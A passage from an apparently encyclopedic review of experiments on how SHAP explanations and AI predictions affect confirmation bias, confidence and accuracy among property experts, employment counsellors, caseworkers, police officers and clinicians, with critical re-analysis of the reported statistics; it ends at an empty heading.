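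To look for confirmation bias, the researchers let the weight on the explanation differ between matching and conflicting cases. They counted an explanation as matching if the expert's prior belief and the average SHAP value she saw had the same sign, meaning that both said the attribute raised the price or both said it lowered it. This was true 49.6 per cent of the time. The weight on the SHAP value was 0.303 when it conflicted with the prior belief and 0.166 higher, or 0.469, when it matched. For a SHAP value of €600, this gives:

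pull of a conflicting explanation = 0.303 × €600 ≈ €182

pull of a matching explanation = 0.469 × €600 ≈ €281

Bauer and colleagues report that people's beliefs followed an explanation about 50 per cent more closely when it matched what they already believed. Someone applying Bayes' rule to a source of known reliability would give matching and conflicting explanations the same weight.

The pull is different from the change in belief. Take two experts who both see a SHAP value of €600 for a balcony. One had thought that a balcony adds €400 and the other that it takes €400 off. The prior belief has a weight of 0.492 in this regression. Leaving aside its other terms, which are the same for both experts or very small, their later beliefs are:

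matching: 0.492 × €400 + €281 ≈ €478

conflicting: 0.492 × (−€400) + €182 ≈ −€15

The first expert changed her estimate by €78 and the second by €385. The explanation contradicted the second expert, who changed her estimate much more because it started further from the explanation's. She was still biased, because she gave the explanation less weight than matching explanations received. With that heavier weight, she would have ended up at about €85 and accepted that balconies raise prices.

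### How confidence changes the result

Confirmation bias should be strongest for firmly held beliefs, so Bauer and colleagues ran the analysis again for beliefs that experts had rated 4 or 5 for confidence and for those they had rated lower. The estimates imply these pulls for a SHAP value of €600:

| | Conflicting | Matching | Number of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €182 | €281 | 708 |
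| Low confidence | €206 | €271 | 481 |
| High confidence | €87 | €268 | 222 |

Explanations that matched experts' beliefs influenced confident and unsure experts almost equally. When explanations conflicted with their beliefs, confident experts gave them less than half the weight that unsure experts did. If this is confirmation bias, it works by discounting disagreement rather than overweighting agreement. That fits the limited-effort account from the previous section, which had trouble explaining why a person would become much surer when a bar matches her belief.

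The two confidence groups may not really differ, however. The extra weight for matching explanations was clearly above zero for confident beliefs (0.301) but not for unsure ones (0.107). If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could have produced it. The unsure group may have had a smaller version of the same bias. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 708 beliefs came from 59 experts who stated 12 each. The 222 confident beliefs came from some of those experts.

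The study also does not show that the confident experts were wrong to resist. They know the market, and the system explained only about 72 per cent of the variation in prices. When an AI system contradicts something an expert is sure of, the expert has some reason to think less of the system. To show an error, Bauer and colleagues would have had to find that confident experts resisted explanations even when those explanations were closer to the truth than the experts' own beliefs.

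### Is it agreement or distance?

A more serious problem is that an explanation counts as matching whenever its SHAP value has the same sign as the expert's belief. If an expert believes that a balcony adds €50 and the SHAP value is minus €50, the two are only €100 apart but count as conflicting. If she believes that it adds €100 and the SHAP value is €1,500, they are €1,400 apart but count as matching. Usually, though, conflicting values are further from the expert's belief than matching ones, and people tend to discount advice that is far from their own opinion, whatever its sign. In a regression that uses only the sign, this general caution can look like confirmation bias.

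In their online appendix, Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter definition based on distance. An explanation counts as matching only if it is closer to the expert's prior belief than that belief is to either zero or the nearer end of the slider. For an expert who thinks a balcony adds €400, the SHAP value would have to be between €0 and €800. They write that their main insights survive this change. However, the overall extra weight for matching explanations falls from 0.166 to −0.123, which is not significantly different from zero.

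The stricter definition removes the general effect, but the result for confidence remains in a changed form. Confident experts still gave matching explanations more weight than conflicting ones, by 0.231, while unsure experts gave them 0.324 less. The gap between the two groups is now about three standard errors, so the role of confidence looks more certain than before.

Even this needs some caution, because when an explanation is very close to someone's prior belief, it is hard to tell which of the two their later belief followed. The appendix shows signs of this problem. Among unsure experts, a close match lowered the weight on the explanation by 0.324 and raised the weight on the prior belief by 0.250. Among confident experts, it raised the weight on the explanation by 0.231 and lowered the weight on the prior belief by 0.342. These changes nearly cancel out, which may mean only that the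 regression could not separate the effects of two similar numbers.

A better test would assign the explanations at random. Researchers could record an expert's belief and then show her a SHAP value €300 above or below it, chosen so that some values have the opposite sign from the belief and others have the same sign. Matching and conflicting explanations would then be equally far from the belief. Study 2 took its SHAP values from a real model, which made the task realistic but did not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of distance. The present data best support the reading that experts who were sure of a belief gave less weight to explanations that contradicted it. Whether the data show this for users in general depends on how one defines a match.

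### Spillover to prices in another city

Beliefs that change while people work with an AI system can affect decisions the system was never meant to inform. At the end of Study 2, every expert priced one more flat without help, this time in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The system had no data from Chemnitz, and Bauer and colleagues confirmed that the best predictors of prices there differ from those in Frankfurt and Cologne.

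The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had put the contribution of a high share of Green voters at about plus €652 per square metre and that of a low share at about minus €613. Experts who had seen them carried the pattern over to Chemnitz:

| Green voters in the district | No aid | Predictions only | Predictions and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low share | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High share | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

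In a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations priced the flat 33.9 per cent lower than experts who had no aid. In a district with many Green voters, they priced it 16.5 per cent higher, though this difference is significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. The effect came from experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed by more than the median amount, as one would expect if the changed beliefs were responsible. There was no such effect for balconies.

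The direction of the spillover is plausible and fits the changes in belief, but the percentages are probably too large. An expert who completely accepted the SHAP value for a low share of Green voters, and applied it to Chemnitz without adjustment, would lower her price by €613, but the gap between the groups is €1,612. Each expert priced only one flat in Chemnitz, and dividing 153 experts among three kinds of aid and three levels of Green vote share leaves about 17 for each average in the table. A few unusual estimates could move such an average by hundreds of euros.

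Spillover is also separate from confirmation bias. Bauer and colleagues did not test whether experts carried over explanations that matched their beliefs more than explanations that conflicted with them. If they did, a false belief that an AI system supported in one market would become stronger in others as well. Bauer and colleagues give the example of recruiters who already think that women are less productive. An occasional explanation that counts being female against an applicant could strengthen that view, and the recruiters might then apply it to jobs for which they use no AI system. Colleagues who do not share the view would ignore the same explanation, so the two groups' views would grow further apart, though neither experiment tested this prediction.

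Unlike Study 1, Study 2 found no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of their price estimates, although the explanations changed what experts believed and what they charged in Chemnitz. The harm to decisions in Study 1 may therefore depend on its particular borrowers or its participants' inexperience.

### Replications and later work

No direct replication of either study is known. This matters most for Study 2, because Bauer and colleagues designed it to confirm a pattern they had already noticed in Study 1, and its main result depends on how a match is defined. *When Bias Backfires*, by Kuhl and Bush (2025), covers a similar subject but addresses a different question. It simulates hiring decisions with biased AI recommendations, and its explanations are counterfactual, meaning they describe what would have had to be different for the system to give another answer.

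Bauer and colleagues (2025) have since planned a trial with AI developers, *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*, which they registered in March 2025. Up to 200 professional developers would build a model that predicts the prices of German flats. The researchers want to know whether developers who see SHAP values will reject an accurate model because it does not work the way they think the housing market works. The developers would rank the features by importance before and after the task, and the researchers would measure how well the finished models predict prices.

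To address a weakness of the earlier experiments, the design varies whether developers can recognise the features. Half would see the real feature names, such as the number of rooms or the year of construction. The other half would see the same data with the names hidden, so they could have no prior beliefs about what each feature does. Within each half, some would receive a tool that displays SHAP values as bars and some would not. If explanations make models worse only when developers can recognise the features, the cause must be prior beliefs rather than the length of the bars or the effort of reading them. The registry entry lists no results.

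## A field experiment with employment counsellors

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) studied people doing their ordinary jobs, whereas the volunteers in Bauer and colleagues' two experiments worked on tasks set up by the researchers. The participants were counsellors at a public employment agency, who rate every newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment (twelve months or more without work) as low, medium or high. Nearly all unemployed people in the country go through this step, because they must register to receive benefits.

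Wan and colleagues do not name the country, but *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a system with the same three ratings at Portugal's national employment agency. Counsellors there use the ratings when assigning people to retraining, CV help or job-search training.

The experiment ran in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors at all six saw a risk rating from a new machine-learning model trained on past cases. The model used 95 features, 89 about the person and six about the job centre. At three randomly chosen centres, counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important for the rating. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the risk most, and for a low rating, the six that lowered it most. For a medium rating, counsellors saw three of each.

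The counsellor then kept the model's rating or replaced it with her own, and scored her confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. Internal rules also required her to look at an older model's rating. The 2022 paper analyses the confidence scores but does not test whether explanations made counsellors more likely to accept the model's rating.

### Working out what the counsellors believed

Wan and colleagues did not ask the counsellors what they believed about unemployment. They inferred it from the ratings, using a type of regression called LASSO, which gives the less useful factors a weight of exactly zero. A researcher can make it stricter until only a short list remains. Here the list had seven factors, which Wan and colleagues call the counsellors' "strong causes":

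- receiving a social integration subsidy
- age
- being over 56
- being between 36 and 45
- having lost a job because the contract ended
- earlier suspensions of the subsidy
- earlier long-term unemployment

The subsidy had the largest weight. Counsellors were much more likely to give a high rating to someone who received it, and more likely to give a low rating to someone whose contract had simply ended.

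The researchers made another list from the cases in which counsellors overrode the model. Counsellors tended to raise the rating for people from outside the EU, people from Portuguese-speaking African countries and people who had left school after ninth grade. They tended to lower it for former students, people with a college education and people looking for their first job. These overrides are better evidence of what counsellors believed, because a counsellor who disagrees with the model must be drawing on something other than its rating.

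Wan and colleagues measured sparsity with the same type of regression, set to predict as well as possible rather than to give a short list. It kept 145 factors when predicting the algorithm's ratings, 121 for the counsellors together and 62 for an individual counsellor. (The numbers can exceed the 95 features because a feature such as nationality becomes several yes-or-no factors.) The researchers conclude that human mental models are sparser than the algorithm, as they had expected from psychological research on people's preference for simple causes.

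The figures are weak evidence for this. LASSO tends to keep fewer factors when it is fitted to fewer cases, and one counsellor handles only a small fraction of the cases. It also keeps fewer when decisions are erratic, as human decisions often are. Nobody weighs 62 factors in their head, so that number reflects the regression more than how a counsellor thinks.

### Effects on confidence

For each case, Wan and colleagues counted how many of the seven strong causes were among the six SHAP features. For a 58-year-old man who receives the subsidy and has been unemployed for long periods before, the six features might include his age, being over 56, the subsidy and his earlier unemployment, which gives an overlap of four. Another person's list might include none of the seven.

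The researchers could also calculate the overlap at the three centres without SHAP, where counsellors never saw the lists. This let them compare cases with high and low overlap at both groups of centres. If explanations increase confidence by matching beliefs, high overlap should increase it more where counsellors can see the explanation.

The regression comparing four or more overlapping features with none starts from an average confidence of 3.878, for cases without SHAP or overlap. It subtracts 0.250 for SHAP and 0.144 for high overlap, and adds 0.284 when a case has both. The average for cases with both is therefore:

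3.878 − 0.250 − 0.144 + 0.284 ≈ 3.77

| Average confidence | No overlap | Four or more overlapping features |
|---|---|---|
| Without SHAP | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| With SHAP | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −0.25 | +0.03 |

Wan and colleagues report the 0.284 as an increase in relative confidence when the explanation fits the counsellor's mental model, but nearly all of it came from a fall in confidence when the explanation did not fit. On average, a matching explanation raised confidence by only 0.03 points on the five-point scale, while one with none of the strong causes lowered it by 0.25. Similarly, confident property experts in Study 2 gave less weight to explanations that contradicted them but no extra weight to those that agreed.

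An explanation that includes none of a counsellor's strong causes conflicts only weakly with her beliefs, because leaving those factors out does not imply that they are irrelevant or work the other way. An omitted factor may even have a large effect on the model's prediction. Wan and colleagues point out that a feature's SHAP value shrinks when the model also contains closely related features. The person's age, for example, could be missing from the list because its contribution is split among several features related to age.

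The fall in confidence also seems to come from a small number of cases. When Wan and colleagues compared high-overlap cases with cases where no features overlapped, the effect was 0.284. It fell to 0.078 when the low-overlap group also included cases with one overlapping feature, and to 0.028 when it included cases with up to two. The high-overlap cases were the same in all three comparisons, and SHAP raised confidence in them by 0.03 points, so only the low-overlap cases can explain why the effect shrank.

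The standard errors give a rough estimate of how many cases had no overlap. At the centres without SHAP, such cases made up only about 4 per cent of those with two overlapping features or fewer. Working back from the averages implies that SHAP made almost no difference to confidence when exactly one feature overlapped. Counsellors apparently lost confidence when an explanation contained none of the factors they relied on, and one such factor was enough to prevent this.

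In a regression that fits a straight line through all levels of overlap, each overlapping feature adds 0.025 points to the effect of SHAP, which rises from −0.04 with no overlap to about +0.06 with four overlapping features. This gives a more balanced picture than the large fall in the table, although a straight line would miss a sudden drop at zero overlap.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues had already analysed the experiment as a whole in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (2021). They found that explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. One would expect these average effects if most explanations contained at least one familiar factor.

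### When counsellors overrode the model

Wan and colleagues repeated the analysis for cases in which counsellors raised or lowered the model's rating, using the factors associated with each kind of override. They now counted two overlapping features as high overlap. The regressions imply these effects of SHAP on confidence:

| | No overlap | High overlap | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All final ratings | −0.25 | +0.03 | 0.28 |
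| Ratings the counsellor raised | −0.09 | +0.18 | 0.27 |
| Ratings the counsellor lowered | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

For raised ratings, high overlap increased confidence more than a lack of overlap reduced it. This reverses the asymmetry found across all final ratings, which is therefore not a general rule about how counsellors react to explanations.

The evidence is weak for lowered ratings. The gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.06, so it is significant only at the loosest conventional threshold, and the linear regression shows no significant effect.

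Part of the problem may be that Wan and colleagues count overlap by which features appear on the list and ignore whether each one raised or lowered the risk. Suppose the model gives a graduate a high risk rating and the counsellor lowers it because she thinks a college education protects against unemployment. The list for a high rating includes only features that raised the risk, so if college education is on it, the feature had the opposite effect in the model from the one the counsellor expected. The analysis still counts it as a match. The same happens in reverse when a counsellor raises a low rating. Some of the overlap in both groups of overrides must therefore be disagreement.

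### The follow-up: were the ratings right?

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan and colleagues, joined by Susana Lavado, returned to the experiment and this time looked for real disagreement. They also had data on the job seekers' outcomes, collected in December 2021, at least a year after the last registrations. The experiment involved 79 counsellors at centres with SHAP and 77 at centres without it.

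To find where counsellors' beliefs conflicted with the algorithm, the researchers used only the centres without SHAP, where explanations could not have influenced those beliefs. They used one regression to identify nine factors that predicted high ratings from the algorithm, and another to identify nine that went with counsellors' overrides. College education was the only factor on which the algorithm and the counsellors clearly disagreed. The algorithm associated it with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower the ratings of people who had it.

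The analysis covers 5,728 people whom the model rated as high risk. It treats a final rating of high as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and medium or low as a prediction that the person would find work within a year. It also separates cases where college education was among the six SHAP features, or would have been if the centre had shown them, from the rest. Showing SHAP lowered the accuracy of the final rating by about 14 percentage points in the college education cases and by 3.5 points in the others, a difference of 10.4 points.

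A second regression separated the ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed. Adding up its coefficients, and those of a similar regression for confidence, gives the following effects of SHAP:

| | Accuracy (percentage points) | Confidence (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating kept, college education not listed | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Rating kept, college education listed | −7.3 | +0.17 |
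| Rating changed, college education not listed | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Rating changed, college education listed | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the loss of accuracy came from counsellors overriding the rating. When they kept it, the additional fall in accuracy linked to college education was 4.9 points, which was not statistically significant. When they changed it, the fall was a further 16.6 points larger, a statistically significant difference.

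Counsellors who doubted the model's ratings of graduates may have had some reason to. At the centres without SHAP, changed ratings were generally 43 points less accurate than kept ones, after adjustment for the model's risk score and the time of year. The gap was only 16 points in cases where college education would have been on SHAP's list of factors. In the same kind of case at the centres with SHAP, it was 27 points. The explanation seems to have made counsellors worse at judging which graduates' ratings to override. This would fit the theory that a conspicuous disagreement over one factor distracts people from other information about the case.

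More surprisingly, an explanation that contradicted counsellors' supposed belief made them more confident when they kept the rating. The additional effect was 0.171 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation reduced confusion. A high rating for a graduate may look like a mistake until the list shows that the model has counted the degree towards the risk. Such explanations made counsellors who overrode the rating less confident, perhaps because they now knew exactly where they disagreed with the model.

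Confirmation bias does not easily explain why counsellors who kept the rating were more confident. The analysis assumes that all the counsellors held the same beliefs, including that a college education lowers the risk. Some who kept the rating may never have believed this, and so had less reason to override the model. Even the counsellors who lowered graduates' ratings may have thought only that a degree makes no difference. The model counted a degree against people, so these counsellors would still have found the ratings too high.

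### How far the results can be trusted

The biggest weakness of both papers is that the researchers randomised only six job centres, though they analysed thousands of cases. Counsellors at one centre share managers, habits and a local labour market, so their decisions are not independent evidence about SHAP. One large centre also accounted for more than half of the registrations in the group without SHAP.

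EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Randomization Inference* explains how to test a result by comparing it with the results from every random assignment that could have occurred. Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if the actual division produced the largest effect of all 20, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, so a test that followed the actual randomisation could never reach significance at the 1 per cent level. Wan and colleagues report significance at that level in the 2022 paper because they reshuffled individual cases instead of centres.

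The researchers argue that only a particular kind of difference between centres could explain the results. If counsellors at the SHAP centres were less confident at every level of overlap, the comparison would cancel this out. But overlap depends on the kind of person being rated, since several of the strong causes concern age, benefits and earlier unemployment. If counsellors at the SHAP centres happened to be less sure how to judge people with none of these characteristics, that alone could produce the pattern, even without explanations. The counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but they differed in how many people they saw each month.

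The accuracy results have a related problem. A high rating that a counsellor keeps is correct if the person stays out of work for a year and wrong otherwise. Unless an explanation affects the person's chances of finding work, it can lower the accuracy of kept ratings only by changing which ratings counsellors keep. The explanations may therefore have altered which ratings fall into the kept and changed groups, so splitting the results this way cannot isolate the effect of SHAP on each kind of decision.

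Local labour markets could also have affected the overall fall of about 10 points. If graduates near the SHAP centres found work more easily than graduates elsewhere with the same risk score, the model's high ratings would have been wrong more often there, and so would the counsellors who kept those ratings, regardless of what their screens showed. The follow-up does not report the model's own accuracy for graduates at each group of centres, which would help to rule this out.

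#### Beliefs or copied ratings?

The counsellors' strong causes may not reflect their own beliefs, because they saw the model's rating before making their decisions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, the seven factors describe the combined judgement of counsellor and algorithm. They assume this is close to human judgement because the counsellors were responsible for the final rating.

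Comparing the two papers casts doubt on this assumption. Five of the seven strong causes in the 2022 paper are also among the nine factors that the follow-up found to predict the algorithm's high ratings. Their weights are also similar. The subsidy has a weight of 1.12 for the counsellors' high ratings and 1.16 for the algorithm's, and a contract that ended has weights of −0.35 and −0.30. One would expect this similarity if counsellors often kept the algorithm's rating, whatever they believed.

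High overlap might then mean only that the model was relying on its usual factors. Counsellors who had read many such lists could have lost confidence when they saw an unusual one, even if nothing on it contradicted their beliefs. The overrides avoid most of this problem, so the follow-up provides better evidence about beliefs than the main analysis in 2022. But that evidence rests on a single factor, and Wan and colleagues report results only for people the model rated as high risk.

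#### The pandemic

Covid-19 reached Europe halfway through the experiment. In the second quarter of 2020, counsellors' confidence was 0.20 points lower than at the end of 2019, a larger change than most of SHAP's effects. Final ratings for people at high risk were about 8 percentage points more accurate in 2020, probably because more people stayed unemployed for a year and proved the predictions right.

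Both groups of centres were studied over the same months, and the follow-up adjusts for the quarter in which each case occurred. This adjustment cannot correct for effects that differed between the groups. If the pandemic hurt graduates' job prospects more in some towns than in others, it could have changed the accuracy of their ratings at only one group of centres. The regressions in the 2022 paper do not adjust for time.

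### A different design in Switzerland

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, avoided several of these problems in an experiment at the employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Caseworkers first gave their own forecast of how long each person would be unemployed, so the researchers did not need to guess what they had believed. An algorithm's forecast then appeared in a randomly selected half of the cases. The main sample had 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Each caseworker handled cases with and without the algorithm's forecast, so differences between offices or caseworkers could not explain the results. The algorithm gave no explanations, so the experiment tests only the effect of a prediction that matches the caseworker's own.

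The agency wanted caseworkers to spend more time on people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people the algorithm predicted would find work quickly. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected them to find work quickly.

Arni and Körtner offer an explanation for this result other than confirmation bias, in which caseworkers would act on a prediction because it agreed with them. Supervisors can compare a person's time out of work with the algorithm's forecast, and if someone with good prospects stays unemployed, the caseworker may get the blame. Caseworkers therefore work harder on cases where the algorithm forecasts a short spell of unemployment and they think that is achievable. Agreement with an algorithm can thus change what people do without making them more confident in their judgement.

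The algorithm's forecasts had little effect on caseworkers' beliefs, as far as the experiment could measure. Caseworkers gave their updated forecasts about three months later, after they had learned a good deal from the cases. They also had little reason to defer to the algorithm, which explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while their own first forecasts explained 3.3 per cent.

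### Proposals for better communication

Wan and colleagues warn that uneven confidence can lead to unfair decisions even when the predictions are unbiased. Suppose two people have the same high risk of long-term unemployment and there is one place on a training course. A counsellor may give it to the person whose risk is explained in a way that fits her beliefs, because she feels surer that this person needs it. Neither paper examines who received help, so this remains a conjecture.

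In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues propose that agencies teach counsellors how the algorithm works in general and where it fails, and discourage them from reading explanations as accounts of what causes unemployment. They also suggest showing counsellors past cases and their outcomes, so that counsellors have more accurate beliefs before they start using the algorithm. They recommend that auditors monitor people's confidence and later decisions as well as the algorithm's predictions.

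The follow-up goes further and sets out four requirements for communication between people and algorithms:

- **Understanding.** Counsellors should know how the model was trained and why it might associate college education with a higher risk.
- **Reciprocity.** The system should have information about the counsellor's beliefs, instead of only presenting its own output.
- **Negotiability.** The two sides should be able to weigh evidence, identify biases and compare how confident they are.
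- **A shared reality.** Counsellors should find out where they and the algorithm have each been wrong.

The experiment tested none of these proposals. The case for a shared reality is the strongest, because the counsellors received no feedback on the accuracy of their ratings. In the experiments by Lu and Yin, people stopped treating agreement with a model as a sign of its quality once they knew how accurate it had been. Such feedback would be harder for an employment agency to provide, since it takes a year to learn whether a prediction of long-term unemployment was right. The agency could use past cases with known outcomes instead, although a counsellor trained on cases from before the pandemic would have learned from a very different labour market.

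Reciprocity would require the agency to record what counsellors believe before they see the model's rating, which would also give researchers the measurement that both papers lack. Negotiability is the hardest to picture with a fixed list of six features, because it doesn't let a counsellor ask why a degree should raise someone's risk or point out something the model missed.

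## Experiments that record a first judgement before the AI's answer

Several research groups have recorded what people thought before showing them an AI system's answer, a measurement missing from both papers on the employment counsellors. A participant judges a case, sees the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and then judges the case again. The researchers can then tell whether the AI agreed with her first judgement, whether she changed her mind, how her confidence changed and how long she took.

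Most of these experiments record a participant's judgement of the case but not their beliefs about the factors behind it. They therefore test the effect of an AI prediction that matches the participant's judgement, rather than an explanation that matches their beliefs.

Asking for a first judgement can also change what people do next. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje had people decide whether two photographs showed the same face. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively made them rely less on wrong advice, but they also disregarded correct advice more often. Experiments that ask for a judgement first may therefore overstate how much people resist AI in workplaces where they see its answer from the start.

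### Agreement is also a sign of being right

The design has a basic confound, because a first judgement that agrees with the AI is also more often correct. Suppose a person is right about 65 per cent of yes-or-no cases and an AI system is right about 75 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right (0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875) or both are wrong (0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875). This gives:

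chance that she is right, when they agree = 0.4875 ÷ (0.4875 + 0.0875) ≈ 85 per cent

chance that she is right, when they disagree = 0.1625 ÷ (0.1625 + 0.2625) ≈ 38 per cent

A participant should be surer of her first answer if the AI agrees with it and should doubt it if the AI disagrees. Keeping an answer that the AI supports is not evidence of bias, or even of the AI's influence, since someone who ignored the AI would keep it too.

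In this example, she and the AI are both wrong in 15 per cent of the cases where they agree. In these cases, called false confirmation, a wrong AI output reinforces a wrong human judgement. Even a perfect reasoner would make these errors, because she couldn't tell these cases from the other 85 per cent. False confirmations alone therefore don't prove confirmation bias. To prove it, researchers have to show that people gave agreement too much weight or disagreement too little.

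### Trust among professionals

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental-health professionals and psychology students a recommendation from a mock AI system for triage (deciding what care a patient needs and how urgently). Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when the recommendation did not match.

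As the estate agent's example showed, both reactions can be reasonable in someone who does not know how good the system is. The result for acceptance is even weaker evidence of confirmation bias, because someone who has already reached the same conclusion can accept the recommendation without changing their mind.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three written scenarios: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each scenario, officers chose between two places from which to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand to find out which place the profession would favour, but they did not record each participant's own first judgement. Interviewees said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape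 by motorway in fast cars, so the researchers counted a recommendation of the place near the motorway as matching professional judgement.

Officers then rated how far they trusted the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average trust | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting recommendation | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matching recommendation | 5.26 | 5.25 |

A recommendation that matched the officer's first judgement raised trust by about 0.4 points. Explanations had no significant effect, although they were short and used the kind of reasoning officers use themselves, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. If anything, explanations raised trust in conflicting recommendations but not in matching ones. Confirmation bias would predict the opposite, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

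Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their main analysis supports this only indirectly. Officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their first judgement, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. But when a recommendation matches their judgement, officers would often choose the same place without any AI. The experiment originally included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown how often this happens, but the researchers left that group out because it was not relevant to their hypotheses.

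A group stereotype can also stand in for a prior belief. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, use the term selective adherence for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their Dutch experiments, members of the public did this as much with advice from a human expert as with advice from an algorithm, but civil servants did not do it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when checking claims for childcare benefits.

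*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Wysocki and colleagues (2023) of doctors' decisions about whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with Covid-19. The doctors reportedly used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions, but did not give up their beliefs when an explanation contradicted them. This selective use looks like biased interpretation, but a doctor who cites an explanation to support a decision she has already made may not have been influenced by it.

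### Switching after disagreement

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first prediction, saw an AI system's prediction and then gave a final answer. They changed their answer in 0.7 per cent of cases when the AI agreed with them and in 42.9 per cent when it disagreed.

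Participants could partly tell good advice from bad, since they switched to the AI's answer in 48 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent for first answers to 72.3 per cent for final answers. The AI was right about 73 per cent of the time, so switching after every disagreement would have made their final answers hardly any more accurate.

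Agreement had a clearer effect on attention. Participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI had agreed with their first. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and 87 per cent of participants missed the instruction. Ignoring an explanation for an answer one already accepts could be a form of biased search. It could also be a sensible way to save time, because the explanation is unlikely to change an answer the AI has just supported.

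This experiment also found the largest effect of explanations. The odds of switching after a disagreement were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart of the factors as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with a text describing them. Highlighting the same factors in the table of data made no significant difference. The estimates are very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for bar charts of 1.2 to 20.7.

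A more serious problem is that Spillner and colleagues tested bar charts and texts in a second round of the study, which used a different AI model from the first, so the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from that of any other difference between the rounds. More switching is also not necessarily an improvement. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read texts switched in 77 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was right and 73 per cent of those where it was wrong.

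### When agreement is assigned at random

In most of these experiments, the AI agrees more often on easy cases, where people are more confident anyway. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What's the Difference?* by deciding at random whether the AI would agree. Their 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice assistant then recommended a diagnosis and explained in two or three sentences how it related to the symptoms. It supported four of each participant's first diagnoses and contradicted the other four, regardless of what the participant had chosen.

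| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time for the final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain the changed diagnoses, since people who defer to a machine would switch whenever it disagreed. But they take the uneven change in confidence as evidence of confirmation bias, arguing that someone who weighed agreement and contradiction equally would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gained after agreement.

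That argument overlooks the people who switched, whose second rating was about a different diagnosis. Take a participant who is 60 per cent sure of her first diagnosis and gives each alternative 20 per cent. She believes that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and makes each possible error 15 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule:

confidence in her diagnosis, after agreement = (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15) ≈ 88 per cent

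confidence in the AI's diagnosis, after disagreement = (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.15) ≈ 54 per cent

After a disagreement she should switch answers and report 54 per cent. Her stated confidence therefore rises by 28 points when the AI agrees and falls by only 6 when it disagrees, even though she has treated both kinds of evidence alike.

The participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it provide a better test. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than the 0.96 points that people gained when the AI agreed with them. But this group probably contains a higher proportion of sceptics, because people who trusted the AI were more likely to switch. Sceptics have little reason to lose confidence when the AI contradicts them, while the average gain after agreement includes both sceptics and people who trusted the AI.

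In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports. Their existing attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes. To rule out attitudes to AI as an explanation for the voice assistant result, researchers would have to measure each participant's trust in the AI and compare people with equal trust.

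The uneven response may also have little to do with AI. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a human partner's agreement raised people's confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

### False confirmation among doctors and pathologists

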